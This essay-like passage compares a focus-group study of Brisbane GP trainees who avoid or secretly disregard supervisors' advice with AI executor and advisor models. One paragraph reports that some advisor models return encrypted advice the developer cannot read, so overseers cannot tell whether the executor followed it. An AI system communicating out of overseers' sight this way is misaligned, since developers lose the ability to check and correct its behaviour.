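A supervisor's response to one call for help influences whether a doctor calls again. *With a grain of salt?* (Sturman, Jorm and Parker, 2020) reports on five focus groups with 16 general practice trainees in Brisbane. Trainees avoided asking again if a supervisor had given poor advice or had embarrassed them in front of a patient. They asked more often when they were close to the supervisor. One trainee had asked a supervisor to examine a patient's abdomen, and the supervisor asked what the trainee thought should happen. The trainee took this as mild "pushback" for asking something obvious.

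Avoiding a supervisor who gives poor advice can be sensible, because the advice is evidence that the supervisor is less reliable. Some trainees had agreed, despite misgivings, to follow a supervisor's advice to manage patients at home, then had to track those patients down after hours when test results showed they needed urgent admission. Others saw the same kind of advice turn out well and changed their own practice. Avoiding a supervisor out of embarrassment, however, reduces calls even when the advice is good.

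Several trainees had disregarded a supervisor's advice, sometimes after getting another opinion, and several hid this from the supervisor. A supervisor who doesn't know the advice was ignored can't correct the trainee or learn that the advice was wrong. A study of sixteen volunteers can't show how common any of this is. Sturman and colleagues had the impression that asking for help usually went well.

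Ignored advice is harder to hide in software, because the record shows what the executor did. But some of Anthropic's advisor models return their advice in encrypted form, which the executor can use but the developer can't read. The developer therefore can't easily tell whether the executor followed the advice.

There seems to be no experiment on whether a model calls less often after an unhelpful reply. If the model keeps no memory between tasks, a bad reply could affect only later calls in the same run. Systems that do keep memory between tasks mostly store the advice itself. In *SynAct* (2026), an expert turns the lessons of an agent's key decisions into reusable rules, and the agent applies them when a new failure matches one of them. The expert is available only during training, so the agent never has to decide whether to ask again.

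Sowietzki and colleagues' controller is the closest counterpart to a trainee who learns from past calls, because it learns from the outcomes of past runs. A supervisor's tone would affect it only by changing the outcome of a run.

Training of this kind could still teach an executor to stop asking for advice when it should learn to use it. If the executor ignores good advice and fails, the outcome looks the same as if the advice had been bad. A controller that can't change the executor is right to stop making such calls, because they achieve nothing.
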